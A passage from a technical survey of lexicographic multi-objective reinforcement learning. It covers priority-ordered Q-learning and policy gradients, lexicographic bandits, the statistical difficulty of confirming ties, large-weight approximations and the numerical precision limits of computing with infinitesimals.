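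γ(1 − γ²) < 1 − γ, or equivalently γ + γ² < 1,

which means that γ must be below about 0.618.

Thresholds fail in the same maze. With a threshold of 1, only the final move meets it, so the agent compares level-1 values everywhere else and walks over the bad tile. A threshold of 0.729 allows the detour but also lets the agent bump into walls along the way.

Tercan and Prabhu tried several repairs. With SARSA-style updates, the policy kept oscillating. They then used "informed targets", in which the level-1 update uses the action level 2 would select from the acceptable ones. This makes the estimates more realistic but can create a cycle. If the agent plans to enter the goal next, bumping into the wall once looks acceptable. Once the agent starts choosing to bump, the estimate for bumping falls until that action is no longer acceptable, and then recovers. A buffer can keep these swings from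 changing the policy, but the quality of the result then depends on the starting estimates.

A more reliable way to handle a total budget is to add the amount already spent to the state, as in the earlier recursion for quotas. In one of their examples, a driver travels between cities with a fixed toll budget, and the state includes the money left. Convergence proofs for ordinary Q-learning then apply, but the table is larger. With several budgets in order of priority, the agent also has to find out how many it can meet together. Tercan and Prabhu suggest adding budgets one at a time or using a binary search, but note that it is hard to tell an impossible combination from one the agent is slow to learn.

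### Lexicographic policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods avoid tables of optimal values. They describe the policy by adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and change θ in the direction that increases the policy's estimated value. Let K₁(θ) and K₂(θ) be the values at the two levels. In the version by Skalse and colleagues, the agent first finds the highest K₁ it can, k₁, and then maximises K₂ subject to K₁ ≥ k₁ − τ. It does this by maximising

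K₂(θ) + λ (K₁(θ) − k₁ + τ),

where the multiplier λ rises when K₁ is below its limit and falls, but never below zero, when K₁ is above it.

Solving these problems one after the other can be slow, so the agent works on them simultaneously with different learning rates. Let β₁ be the rate for level 1, η the rate for λ and β₂ the rate for level 2. If η/β₁ and β₂/η both tend to zero, each slower process eventually sees the faster ones as already finished. The combined change to θ is

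(β₁ + λβ₂) ∇K₁ + β₂ ∇K₂,

where ∇ denotes the gradient, so at each step the agent follows a weighted sum with real weights. The priority comes from how the weights change over time.

The rates separate slowly. For example, β₁ = t^(−0.6), η = t^(−0.7) and β₂ = t^(−0.8) satisfy the conditions, but after a million steps β₂ is still about one sixteenth of β₁. Rates that are powers of t need exponents above 1/2 and at most 1, so the ratio of two of them falls more slowly than 1/√t. In a run of realistic length, the priority of the first objective therefore depends largely on the multiplier.

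Skalse and colleagues prove that the method inherits the guarantee of the single-level algorithm it is based on, whether that algorithm finds a local or a global optimum, but one step of the proof needs repair. They infer that a weighted sum of objectives has no misleading stationary points because the individual objectives have none. This does not follow, since 3x and 2 sin x − 3x have no stationary points, but their sum, 2 sin x, has one at every minimum. The conclusion still holds if all levels have the same discount factor, because a weighted sum of values is then the value of a single combined reward, to which the original guarantee applies.

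Tercan and Prabhu project gradients instead. Their agent improves the most important objective that is still below its threshold, but first removes the part of the gradient that would harm more important ones. A direction with no first-order effect on the level 1 objective K₁ can still lower it. For example, if K₁ = −x² − y² and the agent is at (1, 0), a step of length h in the y direction lowers K₁ by h². Tercan and Prabhu therefore require the direction to make an angle of somewhat less than 90 degrees with the gradient of each protected objective.

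The method found a policy with 90 percent success in 4 of 10 training runs on a maze that prioritized reaching the goal over avoiding bad tiles, the kind of task on which thresholded Q-learning fails. It did so in 7 of 10 runs on another maze, which prioritized avoiding bad tiles. On a tree-shaped task with six objectives, the method found the desired leaf with a suitable angle, while thresholded Q-learning and projection at exactly 90 degrees did not.

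### The 2022 experiments

Skalse and colleagues first measured how learning time depends on the number of levels. They generated random MDPs with 256 or 512 states and four actions, using 30 for each trial, and counted the episodes until the average reward became stable. Learning time grew less than proportionally with the number of levels. The experiment was a weak test of tie-breaking, since exact ties are unlikely in random MDPs. The tabular learners also used a constant learning rate of 0.01 and a constant exploration probability of 0.05, so the convergence theorem does not cover their runs.

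They then compared their methods with three algorithms for constrained problems, RCPO, AproPO and VaR_AC, running each ten times in three environments. The lexicographic learners minimised cost first and maximised reward second. These learners included LDQN, which replaces the Q-tables with neural networks, and two policy-gradient methods, LA2C and LPPO.

| Environment | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
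| CartSafe | Balance a pole on a cart without leaving a safe region | All but VaR_AC learned fairly safe policies. Of these, LDQN earned the most reward and LA2C and LPPO the least. |
| GridNav | Reach a goal while avoiding unsafe squares, with a 0.1 chance of a random move at each step | LDQN was the safest but earned no reward. LA2C and LPPO earned the most, with about the same safety as RCPO and VaR_AC. |
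| Intersection | Drive through dense traffic without colliding | All methods had about as many collisions as a random agent but still increased their reward. |

LDQN's result in GridNav may not be a failure. If every route to the goal adds some risk, a strict safety-first agent should avoid the goal. But the published averages are also consistent with an agent that never learned to find it.

For Intersection, Skalse and colleagues conclude that their algorithms "fail gracefully", because they improve the second objective when the first is too difficult. A designer who puts safety first might disagree, since the agent learned to reach its destination without learning to avoid collisions. If the agent estimates that all actions are equally dangerous, it treats them as tied and chooses among them by how well they help it reach its destination.

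### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has extended lexicographic learning to continuous actions, fixed datasets and large models. In *LPPG-RL*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) object that earlier policy-gradient methods need thresholds matched to the scale of the rewards. Their agent instead takes the gradient for the lowest level and finds the direction d closest to it that satisfies g_i · d ≥ 0 for every level's gradient g_i, so that d doesn't conflict with any of them. For example, if g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1), then d = (0, 1), which helps level 2 and leaves level 1 unchanged to first order.

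Following such directions alone could leave level 1 stuck below its best value. At each update, the agent therefore picks a random number N and considers only the top N levels. If no useful direction exists for those levels, it drops the lowest one and tries again. In variants of a two-dimensional navigation task, this method outperformed LPPO and the projection method of Tercan and Prabhu. Qiu and colleagues prove that it converges to a local or global lexicographic optimum, assuming smooth objectives and suitable learning rates.

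Xue, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards*, study problems in which transitions and rewards are linear in d known features. They bound the regret, which is the total shortfall compared with the best policy. If the linear model is wrong by up to ζ, the bound for level i after K episodes of H steps is, up to logarithmic factors, a level-dependent constant times

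dH²√K + ζdH²K,

according to Xue and colleagues. Per episode, the first term shrinks like 1/√K, but the second stays at ζdH². The model error therefore dominates after about 1/ζ² episodes, or 10,000 if ζ = 0.01.

*LexiSafe* (2026) covers agents that learn from a fixed dataset and put safety before performance. Its bounds on safety and performance errors depend on model size, the amount of data and how well the data cover the situations the learned policy will meet. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) uses separate Q-functions to make agents follow norms. Its agent's first priority is to minimise violations, and its last is to maximise reward.

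Researchers training language models mostly approximate the lexicographic order. *SPA* (2025) ranks harmlessness above helpfulness, but describes it as infeasible to optimise harmlessness fully before helpfulness. It therefore fine-tunes the model on pairs of better and worse answers built to reflect the ranking. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) trains models on mathematics, tool use and safety with one primary objective and several auxiliary ones.

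Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, train one model from several specialists, for example in correctness, reasoning quality and brevity. For each answer, the teacher is the specialist for the most important objective on which the answer is deficient. The method then removes any part of the teacher's correction that conflicts with more important specialists. With four specialists, choosing teachers this way worked better than choosing them at random, and removing the conflicts further improved the two most important abilities. At both scales tested, the method preserved the top-priority abilities better than the baselines.

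A reward described as lexicographic doesn't always rank outcomes lexicographically. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a model to generate scientific ideas, using a checklist with five primary and four secondary items. If an idea meets at least four primary items, its reward is the number of primary items met. Otherwise, its reward is the total number of items met. If each item counts 0 or 1, an idea that meets every item receives 5, while one that misses two primary items but meets all the secondary ones receives 3 + 4 = 7. Five times the number of primary items met plus the number of secondary items met would rank individual ideas correctly, because four secondary items add less than one primary item.

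## Estimation error at the higher-priority levels

The convergence theorem for lexicographic Q-learning applies in the limit of infinite data and assumes that the tolerance τ is below the smallest gap between different values. With finite data or an unknown gap, a level-1 error too small to matter in itself can determine which action is chosen before level 2 is considered. The resulting loss at level 2 may be large.

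### A tie under noise

Suppose actions a and b both have level-1 value 1, but their level-2 values are 10 and 0. The agent's level-1 estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. With no tolerance, the agent takes the action with the higher level-1 estimate, so it takes b half of the time and loses 5 on average at level 2. More data shrinks the errors, but each action is still equally likely to have the higher estimate. The agent would still take b half of the time if a's level-2 value were a million.

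Now let τ = 0.05. The difference between the two estimates has a standard deviation of 0.1 · √2, or about 0.141, so it stays within the tolerance with probability

P(|Z| ≤ 0.05/0.141) ≈ 0.28,

where Z is a standard normal variable. In the other 72 percent of cases the agent discards one of the actions at random, so it still ends up with b about 36 percent of the time. The table adds a second case, in which b is truly worse than a by 0.04 at level 1.

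| Standard deviation of each estimate | Both survive, true tie | Both survive, true gap of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 28% | 27% |
| 0.03 | 76% | 58% |
| 0.01 | 99.96% | 76% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 100% |

With the data in the first row, the agent can hardly distinguish a tie from a gap. With better data, it is more likely to recognize the tie but also more likely to treat the gap as a tie, because 0.04 is within the tolerance. If b has the higher level-2 value and the agent takes such an action at every step, it loses 0.04/(1 − γ) at level 1, which is 4 when γ = 0.99. If each shortfall were the full 0.05, the loss would be τ/(1 − γ) = 5.

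### How much data a gap requires

A designer who knows the smallest gap g can set τ = g/2 and work out how much data the agent needs. Let σ be the standard deviation of a single level-1 sample. The average of n samples has standard deviation σ/√n, so the difference between two averages has standard deviation σ√(2/n). To mistake a tie for a gap, or a gap of g for a tie, the agent needs an error of at least g/2 in this difference, which is

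(g/2) / (σ√(2/n)) = g√n / (2√2 σ)

standard deviations. If we ask for two standard deviations, the agent makes either mistake at most 5 percent of the time, and solving for n gives

n = 32σ²/g²

samples of each action. With σ = 1, that is 3,200 samples for a gap of 0.1, 320,000 for a gap of 0.01 and 32 million for a gap of 0.001.

A cleverer rule can improve the constant but not the growth. Compare two worlds that differ only in the level-1 mean of b, which equals that of a in one world and is lower by g in the other. For normal rewards, a standard measure of how far n samples of b can tell the worlds apart, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is ng²/(2σ²). Pinsker's inequality then implies that the probability of announcing a tie differs between the two worlds by at most

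g√n / (2σ),

whatever rule the agent uses. A rule that is right 95 percent of the time in both worlds needs a difference of at least 0.9, so n must be at least 3.24σ²/g².

If we fix n and let g shrink instead, the bound tends to zero. With a million samples, σ = 1 and g = 0.0001, the bound is 0.05, so a rule that correctly announces a tie 95 percent of the time in the first world will wrongly announce one at least 90 percent of the time in the second. No finite sample can reliably distinguish an exact tie from every possible gap. This limit still holds if the agent decides when to stop sampling. If it always stops eventually in the tied world, then it has stopped by some n with probability 0.99, and the same bound applies to those n samples.

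So an agent can eventually detect any particular gap, but it can never confirm a tie. Without a known gap, only a weaker guarantee is possible. If the designer picks a tolerance τ and the agent gathers enough data to estimate every level-1 value to within τ/2, then every tied action survives and no surviving action falls short by more than 2τ. The amount of data needed depends on τ, not on the unknown gap, but the agent may sacrifice up to 2τ per step at level 1 for the sake of level 2.

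### Lexicographic bandits

Researchers have studied these limits most closely in bandits, which are single-state MDPs whose actions are called arms. Hüyük and Tekin (2019), in *Lexicographic Multiarmed Bandit*, use the term "identifiability problem" for the impossibility of confirming a tie. If two arms tie at level 1, a learner can find out which is better at level 2, but it can never be sure that this arm is lexicographically best.

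They therefore first give the learner some prior knowledge. In one case, it knows the best arm's mean at every level and looks for an arm whose averages stay close to those means. In another, it knows a number for each level that is just below the best arm's mean but above the means of the arms it has to reject at that level. It then tests whether an arm's average exceeds that number, which doesn't require exact equality. In both cases, the expected regret, the total shortfall compared with the best arm, stays below a fixed bound however long the learner plays.

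A learner that knows the best arm's means can also use level-2 rewards to learn faster at level 1. In one experiment the three arms have means (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.9). The third arm is only 0.1 away from the best arm at level 1 but 0.4 away at level 2, so the learner can quickly reject it because its level-2 mean is too high to be the best arm's. Over 100,000 rounds the learner's level-1 regret averaged 12, compared with 334 for a version that looked only at level 1. When the third arm was (0.4, 0.5) instead, its level-2 mean matched the best arm's, so level 2 didn't help to reject it and the regret was 321.

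Without prior knowledge, the learner uses a tolerance ε. It samples the promising arms until their confidence intervals are at most ε wide, and treats two arms as tied if a chain of overlapping intervals connects them. Narrowing the intervals takes about 1/ε² rounds. Tolerating near-ties afterwards adds regret of up to a multiple of ε per round, or order εT over T rounds. The regret from these two sources balances when ε = T^(−1/3), which gives total regret of order T^(2/3) up to logarithmic factors.

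In the first experiment, setting the tolerance too high caused large losses at level 1. With ε of about 0.32, the learner treated the third arm as tied with the others at level 1 and chose it for its reward of 0.9 at level 2. It lost 9,820 out of a possible 10,000 at level 1, compared with 764 when ε = 0.1. Hüyük and Tekin did not use T^(−1/3) in these runs because the initial sampling would have taken too many rounds.

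Their T^(2/3) guarantee counts a loss at level 2 only in rounds when the chosen arm is exactly optimal at level 1, so it leaves out losses from nearly optimal arms, where this problem is worst. Suppose the best arm is (1, 1) and the learner plays (1 − 10⁻⁹, 0) a million times. The recorded regret is 0.001 at level 1 and zero at level 2, although the learner has lost a million units of level-2 reward. Hüyük and Tekin defend the measure by arguing that any level-1 improvement outweighs all level-2 losses. But the learner could have avoided this loss without giving up anything at level 1, so a designer would want to know about it.

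### Knowing the trade-off instead of the gap

Xue, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Lexicographic Lipschitz Bandits*, count the loss at every level in every round. For this they need a different piece of prior knowledge, a number λ that limits how much an arm can gain at a lower level for each unit it loses at a higher one. With two levels, the condition is

μ₂(x) − μ₂(x*) ≤ λ (μ₁(x*) − μ₁(x)) for every arm x,

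where μ₁ and μ₂ are an arm's means and x* is the best arm. With finitely many arms such a number always exists. If the smallest positive gap at level 1 is g and the level-2 means span a range D, then λ = D/g is large enough. With infinitely many arms it may not exist. Xue, Cheng and colleagues give the example of a best arm (1, 1) alongside arms (1 − 1/n, 2) for every n, where the nth arm gains 1 at level 2 for a loss of only 1/n.

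A learner that knows λ can avoid discarding the best arm at level 2 because of noise at level 1. Suppose every estimate is accurate to within c, and the learner keeps the arms within 2c of the highest level-1 estimate. A surviving arm's true level-1 mean is at most 4c below that of the best arm, so its level-2 mean is at most 4λc above the best arm's. Estimation errors can add another 2c to the gap between their level-2 estimates. The learner therefore never discards the best arm if it keeps every surviving arm within (2 + 4λ)c of the highest level-2 estimate among them, and the margins at both levels shrink as c does.

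For K arms, this approach reduces the regret to the order of √(KT), multiplied by 1 + λ at level 2 and by 1 + λ + λ² at level 3. A matching lower bound shows that the dependence on the smallest valid λ is unavoidable. For two levels, Xue, Cheng and colleagues also have a method that doesn't require λ as an input, but its regret grows like T^(2/3) when there are finitely many arms. Over a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for √T.

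Assuming that λ is known is a strong requirement when the goal is absolute priority. Rearranging the condition shows that the best arm also maximises the ordinary weighted sum λμ₁ + μ₂.

Xue, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Lower Bound*, require learners to keep regret low and also to name the best arm at the end, with a chosen probability of being right. One algorithm works through the levels in order and must be told how many arms tie for best at each. If the designer says that three arms tie at level 1, the algorithm samples until three remain, then moves on to level 2. It takes on the order of 1/gap² samples for each rejected arm, up to logarithmic factors, which matches the best possible rate for a single objective.

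Xue, Wan and colleagues compare this input with the usual single-objective assumption that the best arm is unique. Requiring the input is a more demanding assumption, because it tells the algorithm how many arms tie exactly, which no amount of data can establish. If the designer says two arms tie when three do, the algorithm will most likely keep sampling at level 1 forever. If the designer says three tie when only two do, an arm that is slightly worse at level 1 can win at level 2.

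Their other algorithm needs λ instead and uses all levels at once, so it can reject an arm at whichever level shows the clearest difference. If an arm is 0.01 worse than the best at level 1 and 0.5 worse at level 2, rejecting it using level 1 alone requires 1/0.01² = 10,000 samples, leaving out a shared factor. Level 2 requires (1 + λ)²/0.5², which is 4 for λ = 0 and 16 for λ = 1. At λ = 49 it also requires 10,000, so using level 2 no longer reduces the number of samples. Xue, Wan and colleagues describe the improvement as beating the known lower bound for single-objective bandits. This does not contradict the bound, which applies to learners that have neither a second signal nor any knowledge of how it relates to the first.

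In the paper's experiments, with 10, 20 or 30 arms, this second algorithm needed the fewest samples. The gaps at levels 2 and 3 were twice as large as those at level 1, which suits the method. Three arms were set to have exactly equal means at level 1.

Much of this work extends to arms with more structure. *Multiobjective Lipschitz Bandits under Lexicographic Ordering* (Xue, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) covers infinitely many arms when similar arms have similar payoffs. *Multiple Trade-offs* (Xue, Lin and colleagues) covers payoffs that are linear in known features, and *Efficient Online Lexicographic Generalized Low-Rank Matrix Bandits* (2026) covers payoffs with a low-rank matrix structure. *Hierarchize Pareto Dominance in Multi-Objective Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Cheng, Xue and colleagues, 2024) combines ranked and unranked objectives and represents the ranking with Grossone, a notation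 for calculating with infinite and infinitesimal numbers.

### When data can identify a bias-optimal policy

With more than one state, the same problem appears even if the designer has ranked no objectives, because an agent's average reward and its bias (the lasting advantage in total reward from a better start) already act as levels 1 and 2. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) starts with an example that has one unknown number, θ. One policy earns 2 per step on average and the other earns 2 + θ, but the first can also collect an immediate reward of 3. The first policy is better if θ is zero or negative, and the second is better if θ is positive, however small.

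When θ is exactly zero, its estimate is positive about half the time. An agent that solves the estimated model exactly will therefore recommend the wrong policy about half the time, however long it learns.

Boone and Tuynman's HOPE algorithm avoids this with a tolerance that shrinks more slowly than the estimation errors. It tries actions at random, builds a model from the results and runs a version of policy iteration on it. After t steps, it treats differences of up to t^(−1/4) as ties. Typical estimation errors shrink like t^(−1/2), so the tolerance eventually exceeds them by any given factor. Boone and Tuynman prove that the probability of recommending a wrong policy tends to zero for the average reward, the bias and every later level up to Blackwell optimality. The proof assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other.

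The tolerance slows learning when there is a gap between the actions. In the example with actions a and b, let σ = 1 and τ = n^(−1/4) after n samples of each. If the actions tie, both survive with probability 97 percent at n = 100 and almost certainly at n = 10,000. But the agent will usually treat a gap of 0.04 as a tie until n^(−1/4) falls to 0.04, which takes 390,625 samples. If the gap were known in advance, the agent would need 20,000. A tolerance of √(8 log n / n) also shrinks more slowly than the noise, and it falls below 0.04 after about 55,000 samples.

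HOPE's recommendations are eventually reliable, but the agent may never be able to tell that they are. Boone and Tuynman prove that an agent can stop in finite time with a guarantee if and only if the MDP has a unique Bellman-optimal policy. A policy is Bellman optimal in their sense if no action improves on it in the Bellman equations for the average reward and the bias. If several policies are Bellman optimal, a slight change to the rewards and transition probabilities can make one of them the only policy with the highest average reward, and a different slight change can do the same for another. An agent that stops will probably give the same answer in all these models, so it must be wrong in some of them.

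At every level, an agent can stop with a guarantee in exactly the same MDPs, whether its goal is only to optimize average reward or to find a Blackwell-optimal policy. According to Boone and Tuynman, Boone and Gaujal showed in 2023 that learning a Blackwell-optimal policy in an MDP with deterministic transitions requires the bias-optimal policy to be unique.

A guarantee is possible despite some ties. Suppose a robot starts in a hallway and can take two routes to its workstation. The reward is 0.5 for one route, 0 for the other, 1 for each step at the workstation, and 0 for returning to the hallway. Both routes lead to an average of 1, so the choice depends on the bias, yet the Bellman-optimal policy is unique. Small errors in the rewards for the routes can't change the average, because the robot uses a route only once. Small errors in the transitions might send the robot back to the hallway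 occasionally, but that would favour the same route. In the example with θ, by contrast, an arbitrarily small error can reverse the choice.

### Random environments and function approximation

Randomness in the environment increases σ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the discounted total of a run lies between 0 and 100, so its standard deviation σ can be as high as 50. An agent that averages complete runs may need 32 · 50²/0.04² = 50 million runs per action to detect a gap of 0.04.

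Rare harms cause the opposite mistake. An action that injures someone once in 10,000 uses has a 90 percent chance of causing no injury in its first 1,000 uses, and it takes about 30,000 uses to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. Until the first injury, the action's estimated harm is exactly zero, the same as for a completely safe action, so the agent chooses between them at level 2. Tolerance makes this worse, because it can keep the action eligible even after the agent has seen an injury.

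Q-learning also breaks ties systematically, because it takes the maximum of noisy estimates. Suppose a leads to a state with one action, b leads to a state with ten, and all these actions are worth 0 at level 1. If the estimates in those states have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest of the ten is about 0.154 on average. With γ = 0.99, the agent then overestimates b by about 0.15, three times a tolerance of 0.05. Double Q-learning reduces this bias by keeping two tables, one to pick the best next action and the other to evaluate it. Skalse and colleagues adapt it to lexicographic rewards and prove that it converges under the same conditions as their main algorithm.

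When there are too many states for a table, the agent has to use a function approximator such as a neural network. Skalse and colleagues describe this extension as straightforward, but their convergence theorems cover only tables. An approximator that can't represent the true values keeps some error however much data it receives. If that error can reach e at level 1, the tolerance τ must be at least 2e to be sure of keeping tied actions, and the total level-1 loss can reach 4e/(1 − γ), which is 4 when e = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. Shrinking τ over time can't fix this, because τ will eventually fall below the remaining error, which will then break the ties again.

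### Do exact ties ever occur?

Even if the level-1 values are known exactly, two actions in a rich environment are very unlikely to tie, because they differ in many small ways. If the values came from a continuous distribution, the probability of a tie would be zero. On this view, a lexicographic agent outside toy examples behaves as if it had only the first objective, and the designer could delete the others without changing its behavior.

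One reply is that ties often come from the structure of a problem rather than from coincidence. Many actions in a model carry exactly zero risk, and every plan certain to reach a goal has the same probability of reaching it. Estimates may preserve such ties. If level 1 has only penalties and the Q-table starts at zero, safe actions stay exactly tied even with τ = 0, as they do in value iteration. Two actions that lead to the same state with the same level-1 reward also stay tied if the agent calculates their values from a model, because any error in the value of that state affects both equally.

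This reply keeps strict priority, but it depends on the model assigning exactly zero risk to some actions. Walking down an empty corridor carries some risk, and if the designer recorded it, the agent would choose corridors by differences in risk of one in a billion and ignore its task. Structural ties are genuine when level 1 concerns something an action either can or cannot cause, such as writing to a file without permission, but they are much less convincing for bodily harm in general.

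Deliberate slack at level 1 gives up strict priority, but it lets level 2 influence the choice regularly, because near-ties are more common than exact ties. If 1,000 actions have level-1 values spread at random between 0 and 1, the best two are within 0.001 of each other 63 percent of the time. Using targets also gives up strict priority. Hüyük and Tekin consider learners that accept any arm whose mean reward reaches a given target at every level, and show that regret relative to the targets stays bounded.

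Slack also makes choices less consistent. With τ = 0.05, pairwise comparisons of the options x = (0.08, 0), y = (0.04, 1) and z = (0, 2) form a cycle. y beats x and z beats y because each pair ties at level 1, but x beats z because their level-1 values differ by more than τ. An agent that compares every option with the highest level-1 value available avoids this cycle, but its choice then depends on options it doesn't take. If only y and z are available, it chooses z. If x is also available, z is no longer close enough to the best, and the agent chooses y.

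Rounding measurements creates ties. If an agent records risks to the nearest hundredth, 0.011 and 0.014 both become 0.01, and level 2 decides between them. Preferences don't cycle, because the rounded numbers have an ordinary lexicographic order. Strict priority holds for the recorded risk but not for the underlying risk, since the agent will accept 0.014 instead of 0.011 for any gain at level 2. Priority for the recorded risk may be enough for the designer if an inspector or a law uses the same categories.

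Like slack, rounding only moves the sensitivity to noise, here to the boundaries between categories. If an action's true risk is 0.015, its estimate will round up about as often as down, however good the estimate is. Rounding at every step also loses small risks that add up. A plan of a thousand steps, each with a risk of 0.004, would count as having no risk, although it has a 98 percent chance of ending in harm.

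## Replacing the infinitesimal by a small real number

Most MDP software takes a single real reward. A designer can supply one by replacing ε in r₁ + εr₂ with a small real number or, equivalently, by maximising Wr₁ + r₂ with a large real weight W = 1/ε. One unit of r₁ is then worth W units of r₂. But if no policy in the model gains W or more units of r₂ for each unit of r₁ it gives up, the agent behaves exactly as if level 1 had absolute priority.

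### A large enough weight

Take a finite MDP with real rewards at two levels and the same discount factor γ < 1 for both. It has finitely many deterministic stationary policies. Let g be the smallest non-zero difference between the level-1 values of two such policies in the same state, and let D be the largest difference between their level-2 values in the same state. If

W > D/g,

then every policy that is optimal for the reward Wr₁ + r₂ is lexicographically optimal.

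To prove this, let π be a deterministic stationary policy that is optimal for the weighted reward, and let π* be one that is lexicographically optimal. Because both levels share a discount factor, the weighted value of a policy is WV₁ + V₂. Suppose π is worse than π* at level 1 in some state. It is worse by at least g there, and it can be better at level 2 by at most D. Its weighted value is therefore lower by at least Wg − D, which is positive, and this contradicts the optimality of π. So the two policies have the same level-1 values in every state. Since π is optimal for the weighted reward, its level-2 values are then at least those of π*, and they can't be higher because π* is lexicographically optimal.

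An optimal policy that randomises or depends on the past uses only actions that maximise the weighted bracket. Each of these actions belongs to some optimal deterministic stationary policy, so the level-by-level procedure keeps it, and every mixture of kept actions is lexicographically optimal.

If the smallest gap at level 1 is 10⁻⁴ and the level-2 values span 100, any W above 10⁶ is enough.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the leaking plant from the level-by-level example, g is 0.001 and D is 198, so the theorem requires a weight above 198,000. The exact threshold is the largest ratio of gain in the level-2 bracket to shortfall at level 1 among the actions that fall short at level 1, computed with the lexicographically optimal values. Running the leaking plant at full speed gains 100 + ½ · 2 − 2 = 99 at level 2 and falls short by 0.001 at level 1, so the threshold is 99,000.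 Above it, every discarded action has a lower weighted bracket than the kept ones, and below it, the operator should run at full speed. This calculation requires the lexicographic solution, so a designer who can do it doesn't need W.

The theorem can fail if any of its assumptions is dropped. With infinitely many options, the gaps can shrink to zero, as they did for the bandit arms (1 − 1/n, 2), and then there may be no large enough W. With two discount factors, the less important level can outweigh the more important one after finitely many steps. Without discounting, small rewards can add up to more than any fixed weight.

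### No weight suits every environment

As Shakerinava and colleagues recall, no real-valued function reproduces the lexicographic order on all pairs of real numbers. The theorem avoids this obstacle because a finite MDP has only finitely many policy values to separate. The drawback is that W depends on g, which depends on the environment.

The gap can shrink exponentially as the model grows. Suppose an action yields one unit of output and starts a series of k safety checks, one per step. Each check fails with probability 1/10, and an injury occurs only if all k fail. With γ = 1/2, the expected discounted harm is (1/20)^k. Doing nothing yields (0, 0). Strict priority rules out the action for every k, but the weighted agent takes it unless W is at least 20^k. With ten checks, the model has only twelve states, but W must be at least about 10¹³.

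If the data have limited precision, the gap can't be much worse than exponentially small. Suppose there are n states, the transition probabilities are multiples of 1/M, γ = c/q for whole numbers c and q, and the level-1 rewards are whole numbers. Multiplying the equations for a policy's value by qM makes every coefficient a whole number. Each value is then a fraction whose denominator is a determinant of size at most (2qM)^n. Two different fractions of this kind differ by at least

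1/(2qM)^(2n).

A safe W may therefore be very large, but its number of digits grows only in proportion to n log(qM), apart from the digits of D.

Even a weight W that is too small to give a lexicographically optimal policy bounds the loss at level 1. Suppose π is optimal for Wr₁ + r₂ and its level-1 value in some state is L below the optimum. Then WL can't exceed π's gain at level 2, so L ≤ D/W. The level-2 value of π in that state is also at least that of the lexicographically best policy. If level-2 rewards lie between 0 and R, then D is at most R/(1 − γ) in every environment, so the designer can choose one weight that keeps the level-1 loss below any chosen positive amount in all environments, although no single weight makes it zero in all of them.

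### Digits lost in floating-point arithmetic

Making W larger adds only a few rounds to value iteration, as the earlier calculation for small ε showed, but it leaves fewer significant digits for smaller terms. A double-precision number has 53 significant binary digits, and a single-precision number has 24. In double precision, neighbouring numbers between 2⁴⁶ and 2⁴⁷, a range that includes 10¹⁴, are therefore 2⁴⁶/2⁵² = 1/64 ≈ 0.016 apart.

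| Size of the weighted value | Spacing in double precision | Spacing in single precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.06 |
| 10¹⁰ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 1024 |
| 10¹⁴ | 0.016 | 8.4 million |
| 10¹⁶ | 2 | 1.1 billion |

In the example with ten checks, W is about 10¹³, so a state with a level-1 value of −10 has a weighted value near −10¹⁴. If two actions in that state tie at level 1 and have level-2 values of 0.001 and 0.003, their weighted values round to the same number in double precision. Rounding errors also accumulate during value iteration, and an error of up to 0.008 per update can reach a total of 0.8 at γ = 0.99. In single precision, even the weight of 10⁶ is a problem, because neighbouring representable numbers are 8 apart at level-1 values near 100.

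A program can avoid this by using exact fractions, but it will run more slowly. It can also change how it stores the levels. American Scientist's *The Higher Arithmetic* recommends rethinking number formats when routine calculations reach limits like this.

### Computing with the levels directly

The earlier correspondence between pairs and numbers a + bε extends to lexicographic optimisation in general. *A Non-Archimedean Interior Point Method for Solving Lexicographic Multi-Objective Quadratic Programming Problems* (2021) converts any lexicographic problem into one with a single objective, such as f₁ + εf₂. The reverse conversion is possible if infinitesimals appear only in the objective's coefficients.

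*The Algorithmic Numbers in Non-Archimedean Numerical Computing Environments* (Benci and Cococcioni, 2021) proposes several formats to make such calculations fast, some modelled on the IEEE 754 standard for floating-point numbers. *Non-Standard Analysis Revisited* (Benci, Cococcioni and Fiaschi, 2022) defines an algorithmic number as a finite sum of real multiples of rational powers of ε, that is, a finite Levi-Civita series. The "bounded" kind uses only whole-number powers and stores the leading power separately, much as a floating-point number stores its exponent. The program keeps a fixed number of terms, so each operation takes a predictable time.

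Truncation to two terms loses nothing if the rewards have the form a + bε and γ and the probabilities are real, because the real and ε parts then stay separate. It can lose information when infinitesimals are multiplied or divided. For example, (1 + ε)(1 − ε) = 1 − ε² is truncated to 1, so subtracting 1 gives 0 instead of −ε², and two different values are treated as equal.

Division usually produces infinitely many terms. Benci and colleagues write the divisor as its leading term times 1 − u, where u is infinitesimal, and multiply by 1 + u + u² + … up to the truncation limit. The earlier machine that fails with probability ε at each step is worth

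2/(1 + ε) = 2 − 2ε + 2ε² − …

It is better than a single payment of 2 − 2ε by about 2ε². A program that keeps only two terms reports a tie, so detecting the difference requires a third term.

Errors can also move up the levels. Suppose a program keeps three terms of x = 1 + ε + ε² + ε³ and then calculates 1/(x − 1 − ε). The stored difference is ε², so the program returns 1/ε². The correct answer is

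1/(ε² + ε³) = 1/ε² − 1/ε + 1 − …,

which differs from it by an infinite amount. The subtraction removed the terms that the program had stored, and the division magnified the one it had dropped.

Benci and colleagues found an extreme case when they inverted a 3 × 3 matrix with eigenvalues 1/ε + 5 − 4ε, 1 and ε. Every entry of the correct inverse is infinite, but the computed entries were finite, with real parts as large as 10¹⁷. Dividing by a double-precision rounding error gives numbers of about that size, so rounding probably turned an infinitesimal quantity into a tiny real number. The same error could occur in an MDP with γ = 1 − ε, because I − γP is then infinitely close to a matrix with no inverse.

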